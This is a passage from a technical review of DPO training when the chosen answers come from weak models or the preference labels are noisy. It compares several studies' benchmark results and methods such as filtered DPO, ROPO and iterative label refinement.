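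The Think pairs covered 200,000 prompts. Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B again generated the answers, this time with their reasoning included. The team filtered the chosen answers for unsuitable content but not the rejected ones, since a faulty rejected answer may be a useful contrast. The next table compares DPO on these pairs with SFT on the chosen answers alone, both starting from a development version of the 7B Think model.

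| Benchmark | Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | Qwen3 32B (chosen) | Student before | SFT on chosen | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 15.2 | 71.0 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 34.4 | 89.6 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 27.2 | 64.7 | 45.1 | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 55.8 | 88.8 | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 41.5 | 90.6 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
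| IFEval (instructions) | 62.3 | 87.4 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| Average of ten benchmarks | 35.1 | 83.2 | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

SFT on the chosen answers lowered all ten scores, while DPO lowered only MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and IFEval and raised the other seven. With DPO, the student lost the most on IFEval, where the two generators were closest together. But it also got slightly worse on BIG-Bench Hard, where the generators were 49 points apart, so a wide gap between the generators on a benchmark does not guarantee that the student will improve on it.

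DPO also raised the chance of finding at least one correct answer in up to 32 attempts at the AIME problems. This suggests that the student could solve more problems, not just the same ones more often. The advantage lasted through the next stage of training, reinforcement learning with automatic checks of the answers. In a single comparison on the same ten benchmarks, the model that went straight from SFT to this stage averaged 71.9, and the one that had DPO in between averaged 74.1.

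The Olmo 3 result is strong evidence that contrast can help after imitation has stopped helping, but the chosen answers were poor only in a limited sense. They came from Qwen3 32B, which scores higher than the student on all ten benchmarks. The team suspects that imitation failed because these answers were weaker than the ones the student had already learned from during SFT, many of which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The experiment does not show how well such a wide gap would work if the chosen answers came from a model less capable than the student.

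## How poor the chosen answers may be

The Olmo 3 experiments don't show how far below the student's level a chosen answer can fall. Pan and colleagues hold that the quality of the chosen answers largely decides the outcome of DPO, while Geng and colleagues hold that it matters only up to roughly the student's own level. Both groups trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so a difference in students can't explain the disagreement.

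### Varying the chosen and rejected answers separately

Pan and colleagues took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a crowdsourced collection of conversations. They gathered several answers to each prompt, added some from Mistral models, and scored them all with the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. They kept five answers per prompt, labelled best, high, medium, low and worst. Most of the scores are negative, but only the differences between them are meaningful.

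The first experiment always used the best answer as the chosen one and varied the rejected answer. The second always used the worst answer as the rejected one and varied the chosen answer. The table shows the UltraFeedback results, each averaged over three runs. The last column averages the scores on AlpacaEval 2, GSM8K, MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA.

| Chosen over rejected | Mean score of chosen | Mean gap | AlpacaEval 2 | Five benchmarks |
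|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | – | – | 12.7 | 54.5 |
| Best over high | −0.93 | 2.29 | 33.6 | 62.0 |
| Best over medium | −0.93 | 3.25 | 34.2 | 62.8 |
| Best over low | −0.93 | 3.97 | 34.5 | 62.8 |
| Best over worst | −0.93 | 7.61 | 36.5 | 64.3 |
| High over worst | −3.22 | 5.32 | 30.9 | 62.5 |
| Medium over worst | −4.18 | 4.36 | 26.7 | 60.2 |
| Low over worst | −4.90 | 3.64 | 25.8 | 59.8 |

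Improving the chosen answers from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while changing the rejected answers from high to worst added only 2.9. Pan and colleagues conclude that performance follows no steady trend as the rejected answers get worse. That fits Open Assistant 2, where the AlpacaEval 2 score stayed between 19.2 and 20.9 whichever answer they rejected. It fits UltraFeedback less well, because scores on AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and IFEval all rose steadily as the rejected answers got worse. The five-benchmark average rose by 2.3 points, about half the 4.4 points gained by improving the chosen answers.

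The second experiment is also confounded, because with the rejected answer fixed, a better chosen answer widens the gap, here from 3.64 to 7.61. Two rows of the table avoid this problem because their gaps are similar. Their AlpacaEval 2 scores still differ, at 25.8 for "low over worst" and 34.5 for "best over low".

In the third experiment, Pan and colleagues made this comparison deliberately. They built pairs from UltraFeedback with better or poorer chosen answers, once with a large gap between the chosen and rejected answers and once with a small one. They held each gap constant by pairing better chosen answers with better rejected ones.

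| Pairs | Chosen | Rejected | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | – | – | – | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 76.8 |
| Large gap, better chosen | −2.98 | −6.53 | 3.54 | 33.0 | 64.9 | 76.9 | 81.2 |
| Large gap, poorer chosen | −5.15 | −8.61 | 3.45 | 24.3 | 61.9 | 73.8 | 80.5 |
| Small gap, better chosen | −3.56 | −4.90 | 1.34 | 28.4 | 64.0 | 74.2 | 80.8 |
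| Small gap, poorer chosen | −6.59 | −8.08 | 1.49 | 21.3 | 62.6 | 72.3 | 78.0 |

Better chosen answers added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the gap between chosen and rejected answers was large, and 7.1 when it was small. On the other three benchmarks, they added about two points on average. Widening the gap had a much smaller effect. With identical chosen answers, widening it from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8.

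This is the strongest evidence that absolute quality matters even when the gap stays the same size. The size of the effect is less certain, because the judge in AlpacaEval 2 probably scores answers much as the reward model that sorted the training data does. The kind of gap may also have changed, because the answers came from many models. The better chosen answers may have come from different models than the worse ones and differed from their rejected partners in other ways.

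Pan and colleagues describe the quality of the chosen answers as a ceiling on what the student can know. Their results show that better chosen answers produce better students, but they did not measure whether any student surpasses its chosen answers, which a ceiling would rule out. Even the poorest chosen answers in the third experiment raised the student's AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 21.3, although its IFEval score fell by two points.

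It is also unclear which of these answers were poor by the student's own standard. In one further experiment, Pan and colleagues kept the best answers as the chosen ones and had the student write new rejected answers during training, which in theory should work much like SFT. On UltraFeedback, the student reached 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 this way and 35.8 with SFT on the best answers alone. Since imitating the best answers almost tripled the student's score, they must have been much better chat answers than its own. The low and medium answers could lie above or below the student's level, because Pan and colleagues ran no SFT on them. They scored some of the student's answers in order to mix them into the training data, but report no average for them.

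In the mixing experiment, training worked better when the chosen answers were good. Putting the student's own answers into 10% of the pairs raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the other chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor.

### Imitation and DPO across six generators

Geng and colleagues know much better how good their chosen answers are, because they tested every generator on the same benchmarks as the student. They grouped their 21 Qwen 2.5 datasets by the model that wrote the chosen answers. There were six of these generators, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and for each one they took the dataset that had produced the best student. They also trained the student by SFT on each generator's answers.

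SFT helped only when the generator was stronger than the student, and the gain grew with the generator's strength. DPO helped with all six generators, though least with the 1.5B model, whose average is 11.4 points below the student's. Once the generator was about as good as the student, using a stronger one improved the DPO results little. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model improved the student more than SFT on answers from the 72B model. But Geng and colleagues point out that the student had already had SFT on human-written and GPT-4o answers, so it may have had little to gain from more of it.

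Taking the best dataset for each generator favours larger generators. The 1.5B model can be paired only with the 0.5B model, while the 72B model can be paired with any of six models, and the best of six results is partly luck. This bias should make the gains keep rising with the generator's strength, so it can't explain why they level off.

However, it hides the study's two failures, in which training the student to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model made the student worse. No other pairs had better chosen answers, so these should have been among the most useful if the quality of the chosen answers decided the outcome.

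There is less evidence about chosen answers from models weaker than the student. Only the 1.5B model is clearly weaker, and it produced just one dataset, so the smaller gain from that dataset could also come from something particular to how the 1.5B model differs from the 0.5B model.

### Filtering out the poorest chosen answers

An earlier method, *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024), trains a reward model on the preference data and uses it to remove weak pairs. Before each pass through the data, the student writes a new answer to every prompt. If the reward model scores this answer above the chosen one, the filter permanently drops the pair, so the filter becomes stricter as the student improves. Dropping a pair only when the new answer won by some margin generally made the results worse.

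The experiments tested the filter on Pythia models, which are small open models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, the student answered prompts from AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions, and a separate, larger reward model ranked the answers. In the high-quality pairs, the chosen answer was the best of 16, and the rejected answer was picked at random from the other 15. In the low-quality pairs, the student wrote only two answers, and the better one was the chosen answer.

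DPO did worse when trained on an equal mixture of high-quality and low-quality pairs than on high-quality pairs alone. With the filter, a 1.4B student trained on the mixture did as well as one trained with ordinary DPO on the high-quality pairs. The filter even improved a 160M student trained only on low-quality pairs, by 4.1% (standard error 1.9%).

A second set of experiments used dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness from the AI company Anthropic. A quarter of the data kept its original answers, and the student wrote the answers for the rest. GPT-4o then compared each trained 2.8B student with the untrained one. On helpfulness, it preferred the trained student in 54.3% of comparisons after ordinary DPO and in 62.8% after filtered DPO. On harmlessness, the figures were 89.1% and 94.4%.

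These gains are substantial, but most of the discarded answers were probably not very poor. In the low-quality AlpacaFarm pairs, the chosen answer was the better of two that the student itself had written. A third answer from the same student beats both one time in three, so even a perfect filter would drop a third of these pairs at the start. It would also drop one in 17 of the high-quality pairs.

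The two kinds of pairs also differ in the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores. If scores are normally distributed, the gap averages about 1.1 standard deviations between two random answers, but 1.9 between the best of 16 and a random one of the rest. Keeping more of the high-quality pairs therefore widens the average gap as well as improving the chosen answers. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, the filtered runs could also make up to twice as many passes through the data.

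Morimura and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen answers mattered specifically for DPO. When they instead trained a reward model on the pairs and used it for reinforcement learning, a 160M student did about as well with the mixture as with the high-quality pairs. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains the student on its own answers instead of the chosen ones.

In later experiments by Pan and colleagues with a much larger student, better chosen answers again made DPO more effective, which supports the main finding. These experiments don't test the filter, and the results of Geng and colleagues are a reason to use it cautiously. A filter that kept only chosen answers better than the student's own would probably have discarded most of the pairs written by the 1.5B and 0.5B models, yet training on those pairs improved the student.

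### Do the results conflict?

The three studies differ in most of the respects that could affect the result.

| | Pan and colleagues | Geng and colleagues | Morimura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Pythia, 160M to 2.8B |
| Level of chosen answers | Best ones above the student in chat, others unknown | From 11 points below the student to far above it | Mostly the student's own better answers |
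| Gap as chosen answers improve | Constant in the third experiment | Varies with the pairing | Widens |
| Main measure | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of eleven benchmarks | Reward scores and GPT-4o's preferences |
| Passes through the data | Two | One | Five or more on AlpacaFarm |

In all three studies, better chosen answers helped more over at least part of the range tested. It doesn't follow that poor chosen answers don't help at all, and much of the dispute comes from treating these two claims as one. Training raised the student's average with every UltraFeedback dataset that Pan and colleagues tried. Ordinary DPO without any filter also improved the Pythia students on the Anthropic dialogues.

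The two groups' results still conflict on whether it helps to make the chosen answers better than the student's own. Geng and colleagues see almost no further benefit, while in the other group's experiments the gains continue up to the best answers, which were clearly above the student's level.

The choice of benchmarks may explain part of this. In the large-gap comparison, better chosen answers added a total of 15.5 points across four benchmarks. If scores on the other seven benchmarks that Geng and colleagues used had not changed, the average over all eleven would have risen by 1.4 points. A difference that small is easy to miss when comparing single runs.

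Differences in training may also play a part. Pan and colleagues trained the student on each pair twice and used a learning rate five to ten times as high. Harder training can bring the student closer to the point at which DPO would converge, where the particular strengths and faults of the chosen answers matter more. But the groups also used different versions of the DPO loss, and neither varied the length of training to test its effect.

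Even on AlpacaEval 2, higher-rated chosen answers do not always lead to a higher score. The student scored 36.1 after training on pairs with chosen answers from Qwen 3B and 32.8 after training on the original Tülu 3 data, even though GPT-4o had rated the Tülu 3 chosen answers higher. It scored 36.5 with the best UltraFeedback answers. The two groups ran the benchmark with different settings, so this last comparison is rough, but it suggests that a reward score or a judge's grade misses some of what makes a chosen answer useful.

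### Looking for a floor

The next table groups the results of Geng and colleagues' full post-training runs by how the model that generated the chosen answers compares with the untrained student on each benchmark. This allows a closer look at poor chosen answers, because the same generator can be better than the student on one benchmark and far worse on another. The table covers eleven benchmarks and three datasets (Qwen 3B over 1.5B, Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B and Llama 3B over 1B), or 33 results in all.

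| Chosen generator compared with the student | Results | Mean change in student | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal or better | 13 | +7.5 | −1.8 to +23.9 |
| Less than 10 points worse | 11 | +2.5 | −2.5 to +7.3 |
| At least 10 points worse | 9 | +0.8 | −0.5 to +2.1 |

The choice of benchmarks may explain why the benefit appears to fade as the chosen answers get worse. Eight of the nine results in the last row come from PopQA, DROP and BIG-Bench Hard, and the original Tülu 3 data improved scores on these three benchmarks by only 0.7, 1.3 and 0.0 points. Preference training may have little effect on these scores, however good the chosen answers are.

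The lack of large drops in score is more informative. The Qwen 1.5B model does very badly on DROP, yet training on its answers did not lower the student's DROP score. This doesn't prove that the student trained on very poor reading answers without learning their faults, because few of the training prompts may resemble DROP, and the Qwen model's low score may partly reflect trouble with the test's format.

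The clearest sign of harm comes from Open Assistant 2. When Pan and colleagues used its low-quality answers as the chosen ones and its worst answers as the rejected ones, AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.7 to 15.2, but IFEval fell from 74.3 to 66.5 and the five-benchmark average fell by one point. The chosen answers may have been too poor, but the gap between chosen and rejected answers was also only 1.02, the smallest in any of the group's experiments. IFEval fell by 1.6 to 2.9 points even when the best Open Assistant 2 answers were the chosen ones, so poor chosen answers don't explain the whole loss.

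The chosen answers in the small-gap UltraFeedback pairs had nearly the same average score, −6.59 compared with −7.01, but training on these pairs raised the average of the four benchmarks reported for them by about two points. Scores for different prompts are only roughly comparable, but the opposite outcomes make it unlikely that chosen answers become harmful below a fixed score.

For now, the best-supported lower limit is around the student's own level. Chosen answers at that level can bring most of the available benefit if the gap between them and the rejected answers is useful. Poorer answers can still help: with chosen answers from the 1.5B model, the student gained about a third as much as with the best weak pairs, though that estimate rests on one student and one pair of generators. There is too little evidence to say how poor the chosen answers can get before the benefit ends. An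 experiment to find out would need to make the chosen answers steadily worse while keeping the size and content of the gap the same, and score the student's own answers on the same scale.

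## When the preference labels are wrong

A pair of poor answers can improve a student because the label correctly picks the better one. If the label is flipped, the pair trains the student to prefer the worse answer. Every large preference dataset probably contains some flipped pairs. The harm depends on how many there are, and even more on whether the errors follow a pattern.

### Random flips

Suppose that raters prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability $p$, and that some accident then reverses each label with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the answers are. The share of labels in favour of $a$ becomes

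$$\tilde p=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon$$

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to the signal:

$$\tilde p-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)\big(p-\tfrac12\big)$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5, the better answer still wins more often than it loses, but by a smaller margin. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that the ideal student under DPO reproduces the preference probability after flips, $\tilde p$, instead of the true one, $p$. With $p=0.9$ and 20% of labels flipped, $\tilde p$ is 0.74. The student should still learn the right order, but the score difference it should learn falls by about half, from $\log\frac{0.9}{0.1}=2.20$ to $\log\frac{0.74}{0.26}=1.05$.

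Random flips also increase the number of comparisons needed to tell which answer is better, which is proportional to $\tilde p(1-\tilde p)/(\tilde p-\frac12)^2$. For $p=0.9$, 20% flips multiply that number by about 6, and 40% flips multiply it by about 68. At a 40% flip rate, the better answer is still preferred more often than not in theory, but a dataset of ordinary size may be too small to show this.

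Most real datasets compare the same two answers only once, so a flipped label can be offset only by correct labels on other pairs with similar differences. This works while the student is learning features common to many pairs. With more training, the student can start to memorise individual labels, including the wrong ones. Liang and colleagues saw a decline consistent with this when they flipped 20% of the labels in a dataset of Reddit post summaries. The win rate of Mistral-7B trained with DPO was 56.8% after one pass through the data and 48.6% after three.

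### Errors with a pattern

The formula assumes that every pair is equally likely to be flipped. Suppose a fifth of the questions in a dataset involve special offers like the one in the pen shop, and the raters misread "three for £2" as £2 each. They would prefer £24 to £8 for twelve pens, and make the same mistake on every other offer. The overall error rate is 20%, as in the random case, but it is zero on ordinary questions and 100% on offers. The student learns to ignore offers, and more data labelled this way reinforces the error.

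In general, the direction reverses for any group of pairs where more than half of the labels are wrong, even if the overall error rate is low. In the earlier three-answer example, a flip rate of 20% was enough to make a student worse, because most of the flipped pairs rejected excellent answers.

Nobody can find such errors from the labels alone, because the data would look the same if people really preferred answers that ignore the offer. Finding them takes outside information, such as an answer key or labels from a rater who reads the question properly.

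### How often labels are wrong

Liang and colleagues cite several studies that found wrong or ambiguous labels in 20% to 40% of pairs, with both human and model raters. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites two studies that question more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons. Geng and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Dubois and colleagues that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time.

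Estimating raters' error rate from how often they agree requires assumptions about their errors. If two raters make independent errors at the same rate $\varepsilon$, they agree on a fraction $(1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2$ of pairs, so 65% agreement means that each is wrong about 23% of the time. If one of them never made mistakes, the other would be wrong 35% of the time. Both calculations also assume that every pair has a better answer. When the two answers are equally good, raters who pick at random disagree half the time. A dataset in which 60% of the pairs are ties could therefore show 30% disagreement and contain no flipped pairs.

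Liang and colleagues also repeat an earlier study's claim that raising the noise rate by ten percentage points can cut DPO's win rate by 30%. That figure may be accurate for one experiment, but it is a poor rule of thumb, since none of their own experiments showed so steep a drop. They flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in three datasets and trained two models on each. With 20% flips, the largest drop was from 56.8% to 42.4%, for Llama-2-7B on the Reddit summaries. That is a quarter of the original win rate, after twice as much added noise. The smallest drop was from 69.8% to 68.3%, for Mistral-7B on a set of general instructions.

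Some of the added flips correct labels that were already wrong, so the total error rate rises by less than the share of labels flipped. If 25% of the labels were wrong to begin with, flipping a random 20% would raise the total to 35%, and flipping 40% would raise it to 45%, close to the 50% expected from random labels.

### Model size as a label

Labels based on model size are sometimes wrong too. To see how often, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the pairs in their best weak dataset, Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label for 80.5% of the pairs. When they trained the student again with GPT-4o's labels, its average over the eleven benchmarks was 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size-based labels. The student scored higher with GPT-4o's labels on TruthfulQA (62.4 against 57.7) and lower on MATH (40.6 against 42.6).

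Almost a fifth of the labels had changed, but the average had hardly moved. This does not show that flipping 20% of labels is harmless in general, because the two kinds of label probably disagree most often when the answers are close in quality, and reversing such a pair does little harm. Geng and colleagues did not test flipping a random fifth of the labels, which would also reverse pairs with a wide quality gap.

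The high agreement rate is a little suspicious. If GPT-4o made independent errors on 23% of these pairs, even perfect labels would agree with it only 77% of the time. GPT-4o may be more accurate here because the two models differ clearly in ability. Or the two sets of labels may share some errors, for example if GPT-4o favors long answers and the larger model tends to write them.

An answer key avoids the problem of a biased judge. Sun and colleagues could use a key to tell the better answer from the worse in about a fifth of their pairs. In those pairs, the larger model's answer was the correct one about 85% to 89% of the time for search questions, but only about two thirds of the time for mathematics. About a third of the mathematics labels in those pairs were therefore wrong, and training on these pairs still improved Qwen3-8B.

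This may be partly because many of these errors are random. When two models of similar ability each attempt a problem once, which one gets it right is often a matter of luck, and labeling errors due to luck average out over thousands of problems. The pairs that the key could not order may also have helped.

The other kind of error occurs where the larger model is consistently worse, as Qwen 2.5 3B is at resisting jailbreaks. Calculating a separate agreement rate for each type of prompt might reveal these errors, which a single rate for the whole dataset would hide.

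### A loss that discounts suspicious pairs

Flipped pairs keep a strong influence under DPO, which gives the most weight to pairs that the student ranks against the label. ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, lowers the weight of such pairs. Let $\Delta$ be the rejected answer's lead over the chosen one in implicit reward, so that $\Delta$ is positive when the student disagrees with the label. DPO's weight is $\sigma(\Delta)$, while ROPO's is

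$$w=\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\sigma(\Delta)\,\big(1+\alpha\,\sigma(-\Delta)\big)$$

The fraction in front scales the largest possible weight to one, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method distrusts a label that the student contradicts. Liang and colleagues mostly used $\alpha=14$, which gives these weights:

| Student's view of the pair | $\Delta$ | DPO weight | ROPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
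| Agrees clearly with the label | −3 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Disagrees clearly | 3 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Disagrees completely | very large | 1.00 | 0.25 |

ROPO thus learns most from pairs on which the student is undecided. The loss that produces these weights is a mixture of the DPO loss and a second term, $\ell=\sigma(\Delta)$, with $\alpha$ times as much of the second. This term is the probability that the student assigns to the label being wrong. Reversing a label turns $\ell$ into $1-\ell$, so random flips change its average to

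$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell+\varepsilon\,(1-\ell)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell+\varepsilon$$

Flipped labels shrink this term and add a constant, but they do not move its minimum. A student that minimises it on noisy labels therefore learns the same ranking as on clean ones if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5. The DPO loss lacks this property because its values for the two possible labels do not add up to a constant.

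The drawback is that the second term ignores how strong a preference is. It is lowest when the student is completely certain of the majority's choice, whether 55% or 95% of raters made it. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss partly because a softer preference leaves more room for minority views.

The method also cleans the data between rounds of training by discarding the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. In a test on the Reddit summaries, 60% of the pairs with the highest ROPO loss had flipped labels, compared with 34% of those with the highest DPO loss. The filter is still imprecise, since the other 40% of the pairs it discarded had kept their original labels.

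The student writes new answers to each discarded prompt so that the prompts are not lost. ROPO pairs these with the original answers, always marks the original as chosen, and keeps the candidate pair with the lowest loss. The table shows how much each step contributed when Mistral-7B was trained on UltraFeedback. The figures are win rates in percent against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

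| Method | No flips added | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| New loss | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| New loss and filter | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| New loss, filter and new pairs | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

These figures suggest that the filter is not the most effective part, although Liang and colleagues say it is. With 40% flips, the new loss added 3.7 points and the filter another 1.7. Without added flips, the new loss lowered the win rate slightly. Even DPO had a high win rate, 82.7%, on badly corrupted labels. SFT may account for most of it, but the comparison leaves out the student's win rate before preference training.

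The full method did far better on the Reddit summaries. With 40% of the labels flipped, Llama-2-7B reached a win rate of 79.2% with ROPO and 35.2% with DPO. But ROPO also led by 22 points when no labels had been flipped. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the original dataset was already noisy. Another possible explanation is that the new pairs train the student to prefer existing answers to its own. This is close to imitation, which can help at any noise level if the existing answers are good.

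This last step would be a mistake for weak pairs, because many of the new pairs would be flipped. The new loss and the filter depend only on whether the student ranks the two answers in the same order as the label. Unlike the filter of Morimura and colleagues, they can therefore keep a pair of poor answers that is correctly ordered.

None of these steps helps with errors that follow a pattern. If every label on special offers is wrong, a student trained on those labels learns to agree with them. The filter would then keep the flipped pairs and throw out any that a careful rater had labelled correctly.

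### How many flips theory allows

Im and Li prove a theorem about how well preference training can work with noisy labels. It covers DPO and several related losses, and it applies to training that stops after a limited number of steps, as real training does. In their simplified task, the model answers each prompt with one of two tokens. Just before answering, the model represents the prompt as a list of $d$ numbers. Im and Li assume these lists form two clusters, one for prompts where the first token is better and one for prompts where the second is.

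With high probability, the share of new prompts on which the trained model prefers the wrong token is then at most

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are. For $d=4{,}096$, as in Llama models, the exponential factor is about 0.02 when $\gamma$ is 0.1 and practically zero when $\gamma$ is 1. The flip rate does not appear in this bound. It appears only in the condition for the bound to hold, which is

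$$\varepsilon\;\le\;\frac12-O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of training pairs. The square root is about 0.083 for 1,000 pairs and 0.011 for 100,000, so more data lets the model tolerate flip rates closer to one half. Looser clusters have the opposite effect, since the factor in front of the root is 3 when $\gamma$ is 1 and 21 when $\gamma$ is 0.1. The $O$ hides a further constant, so nobody can read off a safe flip rate for a particular dataset. The theorem also requires the centres of the two clusters to be far enough apart.

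Im and Li obtain nearly the same result for a second kind of noise, in which raters make more mistakes when the two answers are close in quality:

$$P(\text{label is correct})=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r^*(y_c)-r^*(y_r)}{\omega}\right)$$

Here $r^*$ is the true score, $y_c$ is the answer that is really better, and a larger $\omega$ means less reliable raters. This model is more realistic than a constant flip rate, but it still assumes that each pair is more likely than not to be labelled correctly. Raters who misread every special offer would violate that assumption.

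We can also learn little from the guarantee about poor chosen answers. It covers a choice between two tokens, one of which is always right, as in the logistic regression theorem of Geng and colleagues. It also ensures only that the model will rank the tokens correctly on new prompts of the same kind, which is much easier than writing a better long answer.

### DPO with an unreliable judge

The strongest result against DPO under weak supervision comes from Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*. They made both the example answers and the comparisons unreliable. In each setting, they trained a small model on correct answers to half of the questions and had it write answers to the other half. They trained a second copy of the small model to pick the better of two answers. They then trained a larger model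 on the flawed answers with SFT, followed by several rounds of DPO on its own answers, using the second small model's choices as labels.

The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), database queries (BIRD) and a mixture of ordinary and unsafe requests (SaferPaca). Gemma 2B supervised Mistral 7B on GSM8K and SaferPaca, and it supervised Llama 3 70B on BIRD. Mistral 7B supervised Llama 3 70B on GSM8K. In all four settings, DPO performed little or no better than SFT, and sometimes worse.

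Ye and colleagues then used the same kind of comparisons to repair the SFT data instead, a method they call iterative label refinement. Each round has four steps:

1. Split the SFT data in half and train one model on each half.
2. Have each model write new answers to the questions in the half it has not seen, so that it cannot repeat answers it has memorised.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the one in the dataset, and replace the old answer if the judge prefers the new one. The method replaces at most 15% of the answers per round, starting with those on which the judge is most confident.
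4. Train a fresh model by SFT on the revised data.

The next table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent when Gemma 2B supervises Mistral 7B. It includes three variants of DPO designed to handle noise better. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, cDPO treats every label as possibly wrong, and rDPO corrects the loss for an assumed flip rate.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
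|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| IPO | 36.0 | 35.7 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| cDPO | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| rDPO | 35.7 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

DPO and two of its variants ended clearly below their first-round scores, and cDPO only slowed the decline. Ye and colleagues suggest that these losses fail partly because they are designed for randomly flipped labels, whereas a small model's mistakes come from faulty reasoning and therefore follow a pattern.

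Ye and colleagues mainly attribute DPO's failure to a dilemma over $\beta$. A small $\beta$ lets the student move far enough from the SFT model to learn the judge's mistakes, while a large one keeps it too close to unlearn the errors it picked up from the flawed answers. When they replaced the judge with an oracle that compared answers with the correct solution, smaller values of $\beta$ consistently worked better. With the unreliable judge, only a narrow range of fairly large values helped at all. Label refinement avoids the dilemma because every round starts from the untrained base model, so the student can change a great deal without carrying over errors from the previous round.

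The oracle experiment also helps to separate noise in the answers from noise in their ranking. DPO with the oracle's labels improved the student even though the student had learned from flawed answers and was choosing among its own imperfect attempts. DPO stopped working when the ranking became unreliable too.

This also helps explain why labels based on model size succeeded where the small judge failed. Geng and colleagues built a quality gap into every dataset by using two different generators. Ye and colleagues took both answers from the same student, so the gap was probably small on average, and the quality of the labels depended on whether the judge could detect it. The judge's labels often didn't help. In the same GSM8K setting, one round of DPO on all of them gave only 32% accuracy, compared with 36% when Ye and colleagues kept just the 15% the judge was most confident about.

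The comparison with label refinement is not perfectly even. On GSM8K, the refinement method sent two answers to the judge only if their final results differed, which removes many ties, and the description of the DPO runs includes no such filter. Refinement also needs three SFT runs per round. Still, Ye and colleagues tried two versions of DPO that borrowed parts of the refinement method, and both also got worse from round to round.

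They repeated the experiment with paid workers, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers to everyday instructions and up to a minute to compare two answers. Label refinement again improved Llama 3 70B more than DPO did, but this time DPO brought some improvement before levelling off. Ye and colleagues note that this pattern resembles their simulations with flawed answers and reliable comparisons. The workers were apparently better at comparing answers than at writing them, at least for requests within their abilities. Problems that the workers could not have solved even with unlimited time would be a harder test.

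### Weak labels and unfamiliar data

A reward model trained on noisy labels may also have to score answers unlike those it has seen. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested how much weak labels matter in that situation. They trained a small reward model, the teacher, on half of a dataset with its original labels, and used it to relabel the other half. They then trained a larger student on the teacher's labels alone. These labels were probabilities, so pairs that the teacher scored as close affected the student less than clear ones. For comparison, they trained a second student of the same size on the original labels.

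The table shows the percentage of test pairs on which each model agreed with the original labels, for three datasets about helpfulness. Llama 3.2 1B was the teacher and Llama 3.1 8B was the student.

| Trained on | Tested on | Teacher | Student, teacher's labels | Student, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | 74.0 | 75.7 | 79.3 |
| HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | 53.0 | 54.4 | 61.0 |
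| HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 68.7 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | Anthropic Helpful | 69.5 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | 64.3 | 68.9 | 67.8 |
| Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback | 65.5 | 70.5 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 74.9 | 76.7 | 77.3 |
| UltraFeedback | HelpSteer3 | 64.5 | 70.3 | 71.3 |
| UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful | 62.1 | 62.7 | 64.7 |

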